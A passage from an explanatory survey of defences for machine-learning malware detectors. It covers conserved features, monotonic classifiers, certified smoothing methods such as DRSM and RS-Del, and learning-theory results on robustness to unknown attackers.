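Tong and colleagues attribute this to the generality of the feature-space model, which isn't tied to how any particular attack tool works. EvadeML reaches only the variants that its own random edits produce. It also took its harmless objects from the same PDFs in training and testing, so a detector could have learned to recognise those objects. The simulated attacker could change any feature outside S, and those changes include nearly everything MalGAN can do.

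The two kinds of training also used different numbers of variants. Ten rounds with 40 files could have produced at most 400, while the constrained search for SL2013 produced 4,461 in 220 rounds. Variety alone might account for some of the difference in results, as it may have in the Android experiments of McFadden and colleagues.

MalGAN is a feature-space attack too, and Tong and colleagues did not turn its output into working PDFs. The test therefore favoured detectors that had trained in the feature space. This matters less than it might for other file types, because inserting objects into a PDF doesn't usually break it, so an attacker could probably build many of MalGAN's variants. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that training on one attack tool can leave a detector open to another than that conserved features protect against every real attack.

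### Why conserved features make a poor detector

If an attacker can't change the conserved features, a detector could use only those and ignore everything else. Tong and colleagues tried this with SL2013, for which they had found eight conserved features. The reduced detector stopped EvadeML every time. That result is partly true by construction, because EvadeML's edits could not remove these features without breaking the malware.

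On unaltered files, however, the reduced detector scored a randomly chosen malicious PDF below a randomly chosen harmless one slightly more than 5% of the time, compared with under 0.1% for the full detector. The reduced detector did especially badly at low false alarm rates.

The reason is fairly clear from the list of features. Four of the eight concern JavaScript, which some harmless PDFs contain, and the others include the presence of pages, which harmless PDFs also have. Because some routes can exist only if others do, the eight features allow at most 50 combinations, and the detector cannot distinguish files with the same combination. The toy detector would have the same problem if it used only a and b, because the backup program from the previous section would score 7, the same as the ransomware.

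The hardened SL2013 still uses all 6,087 features, so it can tell a harmless document with a script from a malicious one. Conserved features only determine which variants it is trained on. This training is also why it can withstand MalGAN. In thousands of training examples, the conserved features stay the same while the harmless-looking features around them change, so adding more harmless-looking features no longer outweighs the conserved ones.

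### How to find conserved features

Ordinary statistics don't reveal which features are conserved. Tong and colleagues used a standard technique to pick the eight features of SL2013 that best separate malicious from harmless files. Only three of them were conserved, and EvadeML easily evaded the resulting detector. They had to let the technique keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. A feature can be a good sign of malware merely because attackers haven't bothered to change it. Malicious PDFs often lack a named author, for example, but an attacker can add one.

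A wrong description of the attacker's limits can leave a detector less robust than no hardening would. In one version of the feature-space attack, Tong and colleagues gave changes to features that were more common in malicious files ten times the penalty of other changes, assuming those features were more likely to matter to the attack. SL2013 trained against this version had a robustness of 10%, lower than with no hardening.

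The method that worked, described in the paper's appendix, experiments on live malware:

1. Take a malicious PDF, delete one object, and run the result in a sandbox. If the file still does harm, the corresponding feature is not conserved. Put the object back and repeat with the next one.
2. Replace each object that seemed essential with one from a harmless PDF, and run the file again. If it still does harm, that feature isn't conserved either.
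3. Do this for all 40 training files and combine the results into one list. Drop a feature if it was dispensable in at least three times as many files as it was essential in, along with any features that depend on it.

Under the third step, a feature can stay on the list if it was essential in just over a quarter of the files, so some malware can do without a "conserved" feature. Testing one object at a time may also miss features that matter to the attack. If a file contains two scripts and either is enough for the attack, deleting one of them changes nothing, so the test marks neither as conserved.

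Once the list for SL2013 existed, the other detectors needed little extra work. Hidost's merging rules reduced the eight features on that list to seven. For PDFRate-B, Tong and colleagues deleted each essential object and found a total of four detector features that changed from 1 to 0.

Finding the conserved features takes 40 malware samples, software that can take a PDF apart and reassemble it, and a sandbox that detects malicious behaviour. The defender doesn't need to search for evasive variants or know what would fool any detector. But the procedure still draws on knowledge of attacks. Tong and colleagues tested deletion and replacement because EvadeML edits files in those ways, and an attacker who edits files differently might be able to change a feature that passed both tests. The procedure also leaves the defender with altered PDFs that still work, although nobody has selected them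 for evasiveness. The conserved features describe one collection of malware, much of which relied on JavaScript, so malware that attacks a PDF reader in some other way would need its own list.

### Describing what can change

A defender can also describe broadly what the attacker might change, without asking what the attack needs. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this using only the tree structure of the PDF format. In its data, the root of a PDF has 42 possible branches. One rule requires the classifier to keep flagging a malicious file whatever the attacker inserts in any one branch, and another requires the same for deletions.

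These rules allow an enormous number of variants, since the branch for pages alone has 1,195 features and an attacker could add any combination of them. Chen and colleagues let each of these features take any value between 0 and 1, and calculate a range that must contain every score the detector could give, without searching through the combinations. Then they train the detector against the worst end of that range. For the toy ransomware, with c, d and e free to vary, the range runs from 0 to 7. The calculation may make the worst case look worse than it is, but it can't leave out the worst variant, which an attack generator may miss.

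Many of the deletions would break the malware, so the rules also cover files that no attacker would want. Chen and colleagues accept this as long as it doesn't cause too many false alarms. They report a detector that provably keeps flagging 92.27% of malicious test files, averaged over three such rules. Its false alarm rate was 0.56%, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary neural network. When they let the attacker insert material in 41 of the 42 branches, the rate rose to 2.3%. Knowing what an attack needs in order to work is useful partly because it lets the defender leave out variants that would otherwise cause false alarms.

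Attackers don't have to obey the rules. Chen and colleagues also ran attacks that ignored them, including a version of EvadeML adapted to their defence. The adapted version could still evade the detector, but it needed up to 3.7 times as many edits as were needed against ordinary detectors.

### Learning the limits from data

Both PDF studies depended on people who understood the file format. Later Android researchers tried to infer the attacker's limits from ordinary apps. In *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022) learned which combinations of features real apps can have, then retrained detectors on feature-space attacks that respect those limits. This improved robustness by 77.9% against real attacks that used changes unknown to the defender. Training was up to 70 times faster than training on working altered apps. The result fits well with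 Tong and colleagues' findings, though it concerns a different kind of malware.

Three of the same researchers then tried to do without generated attacks in training. Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, sorted Drebin's features into groups that tend to occur together and gave the detector one feature per group. Adding a single stray feature to an app now has little effect. The table gives the share of altered malicious apps that each detector still caught:

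| Attack | Original Drebin | Grouped features |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attack, up to 10 queries | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| White-box attack adapted to the defence | 0% | 13.8% |

The white-box attacker used Pierazzi and colleagues' greedy method, modified to target whole groups. It had to add 86 features on average instead of 9, but it usually succeeded. The new detector also caught only 77.5% of unaltered malware, down from 87.2%. An attacker doesn't necessarily have to keep together the features that occur together in the training data, and one who knows the groups can exploit this.

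A feature that has marked malware for ten years may be one that malware depends on, or one that nobody has yet had a reason to change, and dated samples alone aren't enough to tell which. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, divide Android training data by date and train the detector to favour patterns that hold in every period. They give the example of Airpush, a family of unwanted advertising software whose early and later versions differ in their code but both fetch adverts from the internet and keep showing them in the background. On ten years of data, their method slowed the usual decline in detection, but they explicitly leave out attackers who respond to the detector.

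Other researchers use attacks to find the attacker's limits. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues let their attack agent discover which features of the antivirus component were brittle. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* dismisses relying only on features that are hard to modify, at least for Windows malware, because padding alters so many features. But a combination of features may stay constant even when the individual features change. If an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, the count of the first call falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, so their sum is unchanged. The paper's ERDALT method learns combinations that the attacker can't reduce and builds a detector on them. It learns them by comparing original malware with altered versions, so someone must first generate those attacks, and it learns only from the kinds of change they contain.

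## The view that a detector can be built to resist without any attack

Researchers can avoid ERDALT's need for example attacks. They start with a simple assumption about attackers, such as that they only add material to their malware, and choose a type of detector that no such attack can beat. They then train it on ordinary malicious and harmless files. A proof establishes this resistance, so it doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for evasive variants.

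### Detectors whose score cannot fall

The assumption that attackers only add material is common. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which nine out of ten studies on evading PDF detectors considered only additions.

A monotonic classifier is a detector whose score can't fall when a feature's value increases. If attackers can only increase feature values, no variant they make of a file can score lower than the original.

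A weighted sum is monotonic if it has no negative weights. Setting the toy detector's three negative weights to zero leaves

score = 3a + 4b

The ransomware with a and b now scores 7 whatever its author adds. But the detector also flags a backup tool that encrypts many files (b) and has the harmless traits c and d, though it doesn't start with the system (a). The tool's score rises from 4 − 2 − 3 = −1 to 4. Raising the threshold to 5 would clear the backup tool, but the detector would then miss ransomware that has only b. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because the backup tool has every trait of that ransomware and two more, so a monotonic detector must score it at least as high.

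Fleshman and colleagues apply the same restriction to neural networks by resetting negative weights to zero after every training step. Harmless traits still influence the threshold, but they can't lower any file's score. The researchers tested this against white-box attackers who could only add content, and report that evasion of malware detectors fell to almost 0%. They don't claim to stop attackers who rewrite their malware or pack it, which means compressing or encrypting the program to hide its contents. They aim to force attackers to use these more difficult methods.

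### Which features an attacker can only raise

The toy example assumes that the attacker can't remove a or b. For real Windows programs, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, judged in which direction an attacker could easily change each of 13 categories of features. They kept eight categories. For example, an attacker can easily make a program open extra files, but would struggle to remove the file operations that the malware needs. The researchers dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, because an attacker can switch to another server.

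Incer and colleagues had to change some features before they could use them. An attacker can replace one packing tool with another, which lowers one feature and raises another, so they merged all the packing tools into a single feature. They also reversed the features for digital signatures, so that each is 1 if a particular trusted company has *not* signed the program. They did this because an attacker can remove a signature but presumably can't get one from Microsoft.

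With reversed features, a monotonic detector can use a sign of harmlessness, provided that attackers can't acquire it. If e in the toy detector were the signature of a well-known company, for example, the defender could keep e's negative weight. A signed backup tool with b and e would then score 4 − 2 = 2 and pass.

Incer and colleagues trained detectors on programs scanned between 2011 and 2014, and tested them on scans from five later dates. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware on average, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector using all the features. They call this difference the "cost of security". Some of it must come from the features the monotonic detector dropped, and the comparison doesn't separate that loss from the effect of the monotonic restriction.

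Defenders can recover most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging a file if either one flags it. One such combination caught 73% of malware with about 1% false alarms. Its monotonic detector caught 56%, and an attacker limited to the permitted changes could not get any of that malware past it. The other 17% could still be changed to evade detection.

Microsoft uses monotonic models in the same way. It added them to its Defender antivirus in late 2018, alongside its ordinary models. The monotonic models catch less malware overall than the ordinary ones, but Microsoft reported that one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught.

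The idea also works for programs that are already running. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes a detector that scores a program from a log of its activity. Each new line in the log can raise the score but never lower it, so harmless-looking activity later on can't reverse an alarm.

### Reducing the cost

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace part of this drawback to how detectors like Drebin add up the contributions of an app's features. Their detector, MalSets, instead represents each feature as 200 numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position across the app's features, so adding a feature can raise these maxima but never lower them. A weighted sum with no negative weights then turns the maxima into a score. Only this last step needs the restriction on weights, so the network that processes the features can be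 trained without it.

MalSets also uses a general text model to convert each feature's name into numbers, which lets it use features that first appear after training. In the Android data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period did not occur in the training year.

The researchers trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured performance from July 2022 to December 2024. The white-box attacker was Pierazzi and colleagues' greedy method, with up to 100 pieces of transplanted code per app. The table gives F1 scores on unaltered apps and the attack success rate:

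| Design | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

Making MalSets monotonic lowers its F1 score by a fifth, which is still a substantial drop. But MalSets has a better design than the older detectors, so even its monotonic version scores slightly higher than their ordinary versions.

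The larger set of features also helps. A monotonic detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that has all the same features and more, as with the ransomware and the backup tool. Herzog and colleagues found that 32% of malware overlapped with a harmless app in this way when detectors used the usual 10,000 features, but only 3% did when they used every feature.

Another of their experiments compares construction with training on attacks. The attacker altered every malicious app, and the altered apps could enter the monthly updates. The ordinary version of MalSets learned from them, and attack success fell to 24.5%. Its F1 score under attack was 36.7, just below the monotonic version's 38.4. When the attacker also made the altered apps look harmless enough to avoid being selected for labelling, the ordinary version's score dropped to 30.3, while the monotonic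 version's stayed at 38.4. However, the ordinary version was trained only on the attacks that reached it through the updates, so a detector hardened by McFadden and colleagues' method would have been a stronger comparison.

### When adding content lowers a feature

Monotonicity protects a detector only if adding content to the program never lowers a feature, and many common features don't meet this condition. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gives the example of a feature that measures the proportion of a certain byte in a program's text. An attacker can lower that proportion by adding other bytes. Network traffic has the same problem, since adding small packets raises the total number of bytes but lowers the average packet size.

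The same paper tested monotonic decision trees on a standard set of Windows features. At least one of eight attacks got 26.5% of malicious files past them, compared with 25% for ordinary trees, so the restriction did not reduce evasion. With 40 features chosen because attackers would find them hard to reduce, no attack evaded the monotonic trees, and attacks evaded ordinary trees only 1% of the time. But the monotonic trees scored a randomly chosen malicious file above a randomly chosen harmless one only 76.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% for ordinary trees on the same 40 features. Most of the practical benefit therefore came from the choice of features, while the guarantee added little and made the trees much worse at separating malicious files from harmless ones.

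Detectors that read raw bytes have a related problem. Fleshman and colleagues applied their restriction to MalConv, but *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies that evaded the restricted version by appending content. In *DRSM* (2023), Saha, Wang and colleagues found that a white-box attack that appended bytes evaded the restricted MalConv 23.5% of the time, down from 82.5% for the original. A black-box attack that inserted material from harmless programs succeeded more often against the restricted version (45.5%) than against the original (24%). This is probably partly because MalConv reads a fixed number of bytes, so inserted material can displace other content. The restriction also reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 98.61% to 88.36%.

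A guarantee can also fail when only part of the detector is restricted to non-negative weights. *Mal2GCN* uses two neural networks in sequence to examine which functions in a program call which others. It resisted added code only when neither network had negative weights. When Herzog and colleagues restricted only the last layer of DeepDrebin, its F1 score fell from 37.5 to 17.5, and the white-box attacker still succeeded every time.

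### Certificates from a vote over windows

A monotonic detector offers no protection if an attacker overwrites or removes the malicious features. Smoothing is designed to resist any kind of change, but only up to a limited size. The detector classifies many partial copies of a file and takes a vote. An edit that affects only a few copies can change only a few votes.

DRSM, the method of Saha and colleagues, cuts a file into windows of w bytes, has MalConv classify each window separately, and labels the file by majority vote. Researchers call this de-randomised smoothing because the windows are fixed instead of random.

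Suppose an attacker changes p neighbouring bytes. The number of windows this can touch is at most

Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra 1 is there because the edit may begin partway through a window. In the worst case, every touched window switches its vote from malicious to harmless. Each switch takes one vote from one side and gives it to the other, so it reduces the margin by two. If n_m windows vote malicious and n_b vote harmless, the verdict is therefore certain to hold when

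n_m − n_b > 2Δ

Take a file of 20 windows with 100,000 bytes each, and a vote of 15 to 5 for malicious:

| Size of the edit | Windows it can touch | Worst possible vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 bytes | 3 | 12 to 8 | malicious |
| 350,000 bytes | 5 | 10 to 10 | tie |
| 450,000 bytes | 6 | 9 to 11 | harmless |

The margin is 10, so the formula guarantees that the verdict will hold against the edit of 150,000 bytes but not against the one of 350,000. Saha and colleagues count a tie as malicious, so the verdict would also hold against the 350,000-byte edit, but an edit of 450,000 bytes could flip it.

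With more windows, a given edit affects a smaller share of the votes, but each window contains less evidence. With 8 windows, DRSM classified 97.79% of unaltered files correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of files that it classifies correctly and for which the guarantee holds, was 40.85% for edits of up to 250,000 bytes. With 24 windows, accuracy on unaltered files fell to 90.24%, while certified accuracy for edits of up to 240,000 bytes rose to 45.1%. About half the test files were malicious, so a detector with 90% accuracy misses a good deal of malware, raises far too many false alarms for everyday use, or both.

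The guarantee applies only to changes within a single block of bytes. An attacker could affect every vote by changing just 20 bytes, one in each of the 20 windows. The formula also requires the bytes outside the edit to stay where they are. Inserting bytes near the start of a file shifts the rest, which can change every later window. This may be why an attack that extends the file's header still evaded the 8-window detector 78% of the time, although Saha and colleagues treat that attack as covered.

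### Certificates from random deletion

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, object that many published attacks change more than one block. Their certificate covers a number of bytes inserted, deleted or replaced anywhere in the file. The detector makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with probability p, and uses MalConv to classify what is left. They train MalConv on files with bytes deleted in a similar way. Let μ be the share of copies that MalConv classifies as malicious.

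Suppose an attacker makes r such edits. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes every byte that differs between the two versions. What is left could then equally have come from the original file, so the attack has had no effect on that copy. The attacker can influence at most a share 1 − p^r of the votes, and the verdict holds as long as

μ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2

With p = 0.995 and a unanimous vote, r can be at most 138. In practice, the detector estimates μ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee is slightly smaller and holds only with high probability. The median certificate in the main experiment covered 137 bytes. The detector classified 96.5% of unaltered files correctly, compared with 98.9% without smoothing, and its certified accuracy for 128 bytes was 91%.

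A much larger certificate would require deleting almost the whole file. To cover 10,000 bytes, p would have to be about 0.99993, which leaves about 17 bytes of a 250,000-byte program. When Huang and colleagues raised p to 0.999, the median certificate grew to 688 bytes, but accuracy on unaltered files fell to 83.7%. On a second collection of malware, accuracy had already fallen to 86.9% when the median certificate was only 68 bytes.

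The detector can give stronger guarantees for malicious files if it needs fewer votes to call a file malicious. This weakens the guarantees for harmless files, which the defender can accept because developers of harmless software have little reason to disguise it as malware. Lowering the number of votes required raised the median certificate for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy.

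### A certificate in the feature space

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply voting to a program's features instead of its bytes. They divide the 2,381 features of a Windows program into groups of about 50, set a random fifth of the groups to zero, and add random noise to a tenth of the features that remain. The detector classifies 50 such copies and takes the majority verdict. The certificate is a distance R in the feature space:

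R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_low)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p_low is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that agree with the majority. The function Φ⁻¹ converts that estimate into a number of standard deviations. In the paper's example, 90 of 100 copies agree, p_low is about 0.78 and σ is 0.3, which gives R ≈ 0.23.

Accuracy on unaltered files was 99.81%, as good as the ordinary detector's, but the certificate is doubtful. Its formula comes from a method that adds noise to every feature, which blurs the difference between a file and its altered version. Giri and colleagues add no noise to most features, so changes to those features aren't blurred and the standard proof doesn't apply to their detector.

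Even a valid distance of 0.23 would be hard to interpret, because an attacker edits programs rather than features. One feature is the file's size. Unless the defender rescales that feature, adding a single byte changes it by 1, which is more than the certified distance.

The experiments do little to settle this question. Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a tool that changes a program's code but not what it does, and the ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of it. Its detection rate fell to 94.77% only when the researchers also disturbed the features directly, much as they had when training the new detector. The new detector caught 99.86% in both cases.

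### Certified sizes and real attacks

The detectors were tested on different files, so the accuracies below aren't strictly comparable, but the differences in what they cover are large:

| Detector | Accuracy on unaltered files | Certified accuracy | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRSM, 8 windows | 97.79% | 40.85% | one block of up to 250,000 bytes |
| DRSM, 24 windows | 90.24% | 53.97% | one block of up to 80,000 bytes |
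| RS-Del, 99.5% deleted | 96.5% | 91% | up to 128 single-byte edits anywhere |
| Giri and colleagues | 99.81% | none given | a distance in feature space, 0.23 in the example |

In Saha and colleagues' tests, the attack that appends bytes could add about 10,000 of them, which is well within the size DRSM can cover but roughly 80 times too large for RS-Del. The Disp attack, which moves pieces of code around, could change up to 1% of a file. Its changes are scattered, so DRSM's guarantee doesn't apply. RS-Del allows scattered changes, but its median certificate covers only about 0.06% of a file. When Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks without limiting their size, four produced variants well outside the range RS-Del could certify.

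Small certificates can still be useful. Huang and colleagues ran hand-written detection rules of a widely used type on a collection of programs and found that, in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could presumably evade most of those rules with edits small enough for RS-Del to cover.

Both methods have also helped in tests against particular attacks beyond their guarantees, though these results don't guarantee resistance. In Saha and colleagues' tests, Disp evaded the original MalConv 89.5% of the time, DRSM with 8 windows 35.5% of the time, and DRSM with 24 windows 1% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' tests, RS-Del reduced Disp's success rate by 20 percentage points.

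### The attacker inside the guarantee

Each of these guarantees depends on a description of what the attacker can do. For monotonic detectors, the attacker can only increase feature values. For DRSM, the attacker can change one block of limited length, and for RS-Del, the attacker can change a limited number of bytes. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* makes this dependence explicit by defining robustness relative to a list of permitted changes.

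It also proves that every detector robust to such a list is equivalent to a monotonic detector on some set of features. This doesn't tell a defender how to find good features, because the only feature could be the robust detector's own verdict, which by definition no permitted change can turn from malicious to harmless. The theorem also offers no protection against changes missing from the list.

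The attacks a detector withstands depend partly on how its designers describe the changes an attacker can make. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on PDFs, monotonic classifiers had the strongest guarantees against insertions, but detectors trained to withstand both insertions and deletions did better than them against attackers who weren't restricted to particular kinds of changes.

The descriptions also require different knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about malware could build DRSM or RS-Del, although choosing a useful size for the certificate requires some idea of how much attackers change. Incer and colleagues had to know much more, such as which operations ransomware can't do without. But nobody had to produce an evasive variant to build any of these detectors, only to test them.

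Knowledge of this kind can go out of date. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers couldn't get signatures from trusted companies, and counted only well-known signers. Microsoft has since described attackers who impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and the LockerGoga ransomware, which carried a valid signature. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures for this reason. If e is a signature in the toy detector, ransomware that has only trait b scores 4. If its author gets the signature, the score falls to 2 and the ransomware passes, even though the proof is still correct.

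## What learning theory proves about access to an attacker

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) asked whether a learner needs a description of the attacker's limits, as monotonic and smoothed detectors do, or could become robust just by seeing attacks. They answered with theorems about learning in general, so their results don't depend on how good current attack generators are.

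### Ways to learn about the attacker

The learner's aim is a detector h with a low robust risk:

R(h) = average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of 1(h(x′) ≠ y) ]

The symbols are the same as in the adversarial training objective, but the loss is now 1(…), which is 1 if the detector mislabels x′ and 0 otherwise. A file therefore counts as an error if the detector mislabels even one of its variants, as the original toy detector does with a variant of the ransomware. The average is over all the files the detector will ever process, so the learner can only estimate it.

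A learner could have four kinds of access to the attacker:

- With explicit knowledge, it has a full description of the perturbation sets.
- A perfect attack oracle takes a detector and a labelled file. It either returns a variant that the detector gets wrong or confirms that there is none.
- An imperfect attack oracle may fail to find a variant that exists. Real attack generators are of this kind.
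- With a live attacker, the learner sees each attack that succeeds, finds out the correct label, and updates the detector.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

How much access the learner needs depends on the class of detectors it can choose from, such as all weighted sums of certain features. In one very simple class, each detector flags any program that opens at least t files, where the cut-point t is a whole number from 1 to 8.

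The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of programs to which the rules can give every possible combination of labels. Suppose each rule uses a cut-point on the number of files a program opens. A program that opens five files can get either label, because cut-point 3 flags it and cut-point 7 doesn't. But no rule flags a program that opens three files and passes one that opens six, so the VC dimension is 1, and adding more cut-points doesn't change it. When programs arrive at random and nobody alters them, a learner can learn a class of rules from examples if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension.

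The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force by choosing the files. The learner labels each file, and the opponent then reveals the correct label. At least one rule in the class must fit all the labels revealed so far. With eight cut-points, the opponent can start with a program that opens four files. If the learner flags it, the opponent declares it harmless, which leaves cut-points 5 to 8. If the learner passes it, the opponent declares it malicious, which leaves 1 to 4. The opponent can halve the options twice more, so the learner makes three mistakes. A learner that always follows the majority of the remaining rules never makes more than three, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

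For N cut-points, the Littlestone dimension is log₂ N, rounded down, which is 9 for a thousand cut-points and 19 for a million. If the cut-point can be any real number, the opponent can keep halving the range of possible cut-points forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1.

### Learning from a perfect attack oracle

Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner with a perfect attack oracle, but no description of the perturbation sets, can robustly learn a class exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Theorists call such classes online learnable.

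For these classes, a simple procedure works. It resembles the retraining loop of adversarial training:

1. Start with a learner that makes at most L mistakes against any opponent, where L is the Littlestone dimension.
2. Submit the current detector to the oracle along with each training file in turn.
3. Whenever the oracle returns a variant, show it to the learner with its correct label and update the detector.
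4. Stop after a full pass through the training files in which the oracle finds nothing.

The learner misclassifies every variant the oracle returns, so the oracle can return at most L variants, or three in the example with eight cut-points. This assumes that some rule in the class classifies every variant correctly. The number of training files needed grows in proportion to L, and the number of oracle calls is roughly L times the number of training files.

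To see why an infinite Littlestone dimension is a problem, suppose harmless programs open no files and malicious ones open eight. The attacker can reduce the malicious programs' count to s and raise the harmless programs' count to s − 1, but the learner doesn't know s. Only the rule with cut-point s classifies every variant correctly. The training data is the same whatever s is, so the learner can find s only by calling the oracle. If the learner submits cut-point 5 and s is lower, the oracle can return a malicious program that opens four files, which shows only that s is at most 4. The learner has to keep narrowing the options, much as it did against the opponent.

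For N possible cut-points, Montasser and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least ½ log₂(N − 1) calls, which is about 10 for a million cut-points. This is true even if the learner knows the exact distribution of unaltered files. If the cut-point can be any real number, no finite number of calls is enough. Their lower bound for classes in general is much weaker and grows only with log log L.

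The example is harder than malware detection in one respect, because the attacker also changes harmless programs. If only malicious programs change, the defender can set the cut-point just above the highest count in any harmless training program. This requires no oracle and catches every malicious variant that the correct rule would catch. With enough training files, it also raises few false alarms. More complicated classes of rules may have no such safe choice.

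The opponent in the proof can also choose variants with perfect precision. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) cites earlier results in which some randomness in the opponent's choices makes the VC dimension decisive again. Attackers who edit real programs don't fully control the side effects, but it is unclear whether those are random enough for the results to apply.

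### When the learner knows the perturbation sets

A learner who knows that s is 5 can choose cut-point 5 immediately. More generally, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) had already proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a learner who knows the perturbation sets can robustly learn any class with finite VC dimension. That includes the rules with real-number cut-points, for which even a perfect oracle isn't enough.

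The word "improperly" in the title limits the result to learners that can combine several rules from the class, for example by majority vote. A proper learner has to pick one rule. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class with a VC dimension of 1 in which one rule is perfectly robust, but no proper learner can reliably find it, even with unlimited training files. Each rule in the class has its own weak spots, and a rule that is robust around every training file can still have weak spots around files the learner hasn't seen.

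Adversarial training usually picks the single model with the lowest worst-case loss on the training files. Even if the attack generator found the worst variant of each one, the chosen model could be easy to evade on new files.

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, gives a simple remedy in which the learner draws many random samples from its training files, finds the most robust rule for each sample, and takes a majority vote among the rules. A variant that fools one rule is unlikely to fool most of them. The number of training files needed grows only in proportion to the VC dimension, whereas the best earlier bound grew exponentially. For some classes, the number of voting rules still has to grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and Montasser proves that no learner that works by repeatedly finding a most robust rule can avoid this.

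The same method also helps a learner that has only a perfect oracle. It reduces the bound on the number of oracle calls from exponential to polynomial in the VC dimension and a related measure. But the bound is still proportional to the Littlestone dimension, so the method doesn't remove the advantage of knowing the perturbation sets.

A description of the attacker's limits can therefore help a learner more than an oracle that produces attacks, even a perfect one. The description isn't necessarily easier for a defender to get, because, as Montasser and colleagues point out, whoever programs a perfect oracle has to specify the perturbation sets inside it. Somebody has to know the attacker's limits in both cases, and the theorems compare only what the learner can see.

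A defender who has written an attack generator has also specified a capability set, and may do better to use that set directly, as Chen and colleagues did for PDFs. This isn't always practical. The theorems bound the number of training files and oracle calls, not computing time, and finding the most robust rule can take far too long even with a complete description of the set. An attack generator is still useful for approximating that calculation.

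### Incomplete descriptions

Most defenders only partly know the attacker's limits. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies learners that have a list of candidate descriptions of those limits, one of which is correct.

Suppose the attacker can append up to k bytes to a file, but the defender doesn't know k. The candidate attackers are nested, because one who can append 2,000 bytes can also append 1,000. The learner can assume the largest k for which some rule classifies every variant of every training file correctly, and protection against that k also covers smaller values. Lechner and colleagues prove that for nested candidates, a finite VC dimension is enough and the learner needs no oracle, provided some rule in the class is perfectly robust. If no rule is perfectly robust, the training files alone may not be enough, but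 a perfect oracle solves the problem by showing which candidates are large enough.

Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, considers an opponent who chooses both the files and the changes, and a learner with a finite list of candidates that don't have to be nested. The learner runs one predictor per candidate, follows the majority, and drops every predictor that makes a mistake. When none are left, it brings them all back and starts again. The total number of mistakes is at most

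(L* + 1) · log₂ |G|

where |G| is the number of candidates and L* is a version of the Littlestone dimension for the correct one. If L* is 3, a list of 1,000 candidates leads to at most about 40 mistakes, and doubling the list adds only four more. A defender can therefore afford to include many guesses. The guarantee doesn't cover an attack that is outside the correct candidate's limits, such as the ransomware that encrypts files without registering trait b.

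### Imperfect oracles and live attackers

Montasser and colleagues can guarantee much less with an imperfect oracle. Their method keeps updating the detector until one version has resisted enough attacks. That version will probably block future attacks from the same generator, as long as the generator doesn't adapt. A different generator may still evade it easily, as MalGAN evaded the PDF detectors trained on EvadeML's attacks.

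Against a live attacker, the guarantee covers any method of attack, including new ones. If some rule in the class classifies every variant correctly, at most L attacks will ever succeed. For a rule with a million possible cut-points, L is 19. But each successful attack would be a real break-in, and the defender would have to notice it and identify the file responsible.

For larger detectors, the limit is much less reassuring. The Littlestone dimension of a class can't exceed the number of bits needed to store one of its rules, because each forced mistake rules out at least half of the remaining rules. The dimension is therefore always finite on a real computer, and for a cut-point stored in 32 bits it is at most 32. By the same calculation, a model with a million 32-bit settings has a limit of 32 million successful attacks, although the true figure may be much lower.

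### Refusing to classify some files

A detector that has to label every file can't withstand arbitrary attacks. An attacker who finds one file that it gets wrong can submit copies of that file forever. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, therefore allow the detector to abstain. Their guarantee needs no perturbation sets at all. The attacker knows the training data and the algorithm, and can replace any of the test files with anything. The procedure is as follows:

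1. Train a detector h on n labelled files.
2. Collect n unlabelled test files, any of which the attacker may have replaced.
3. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every training file but disagrees with it on many test files.
4. Reject every file on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such rule is left.

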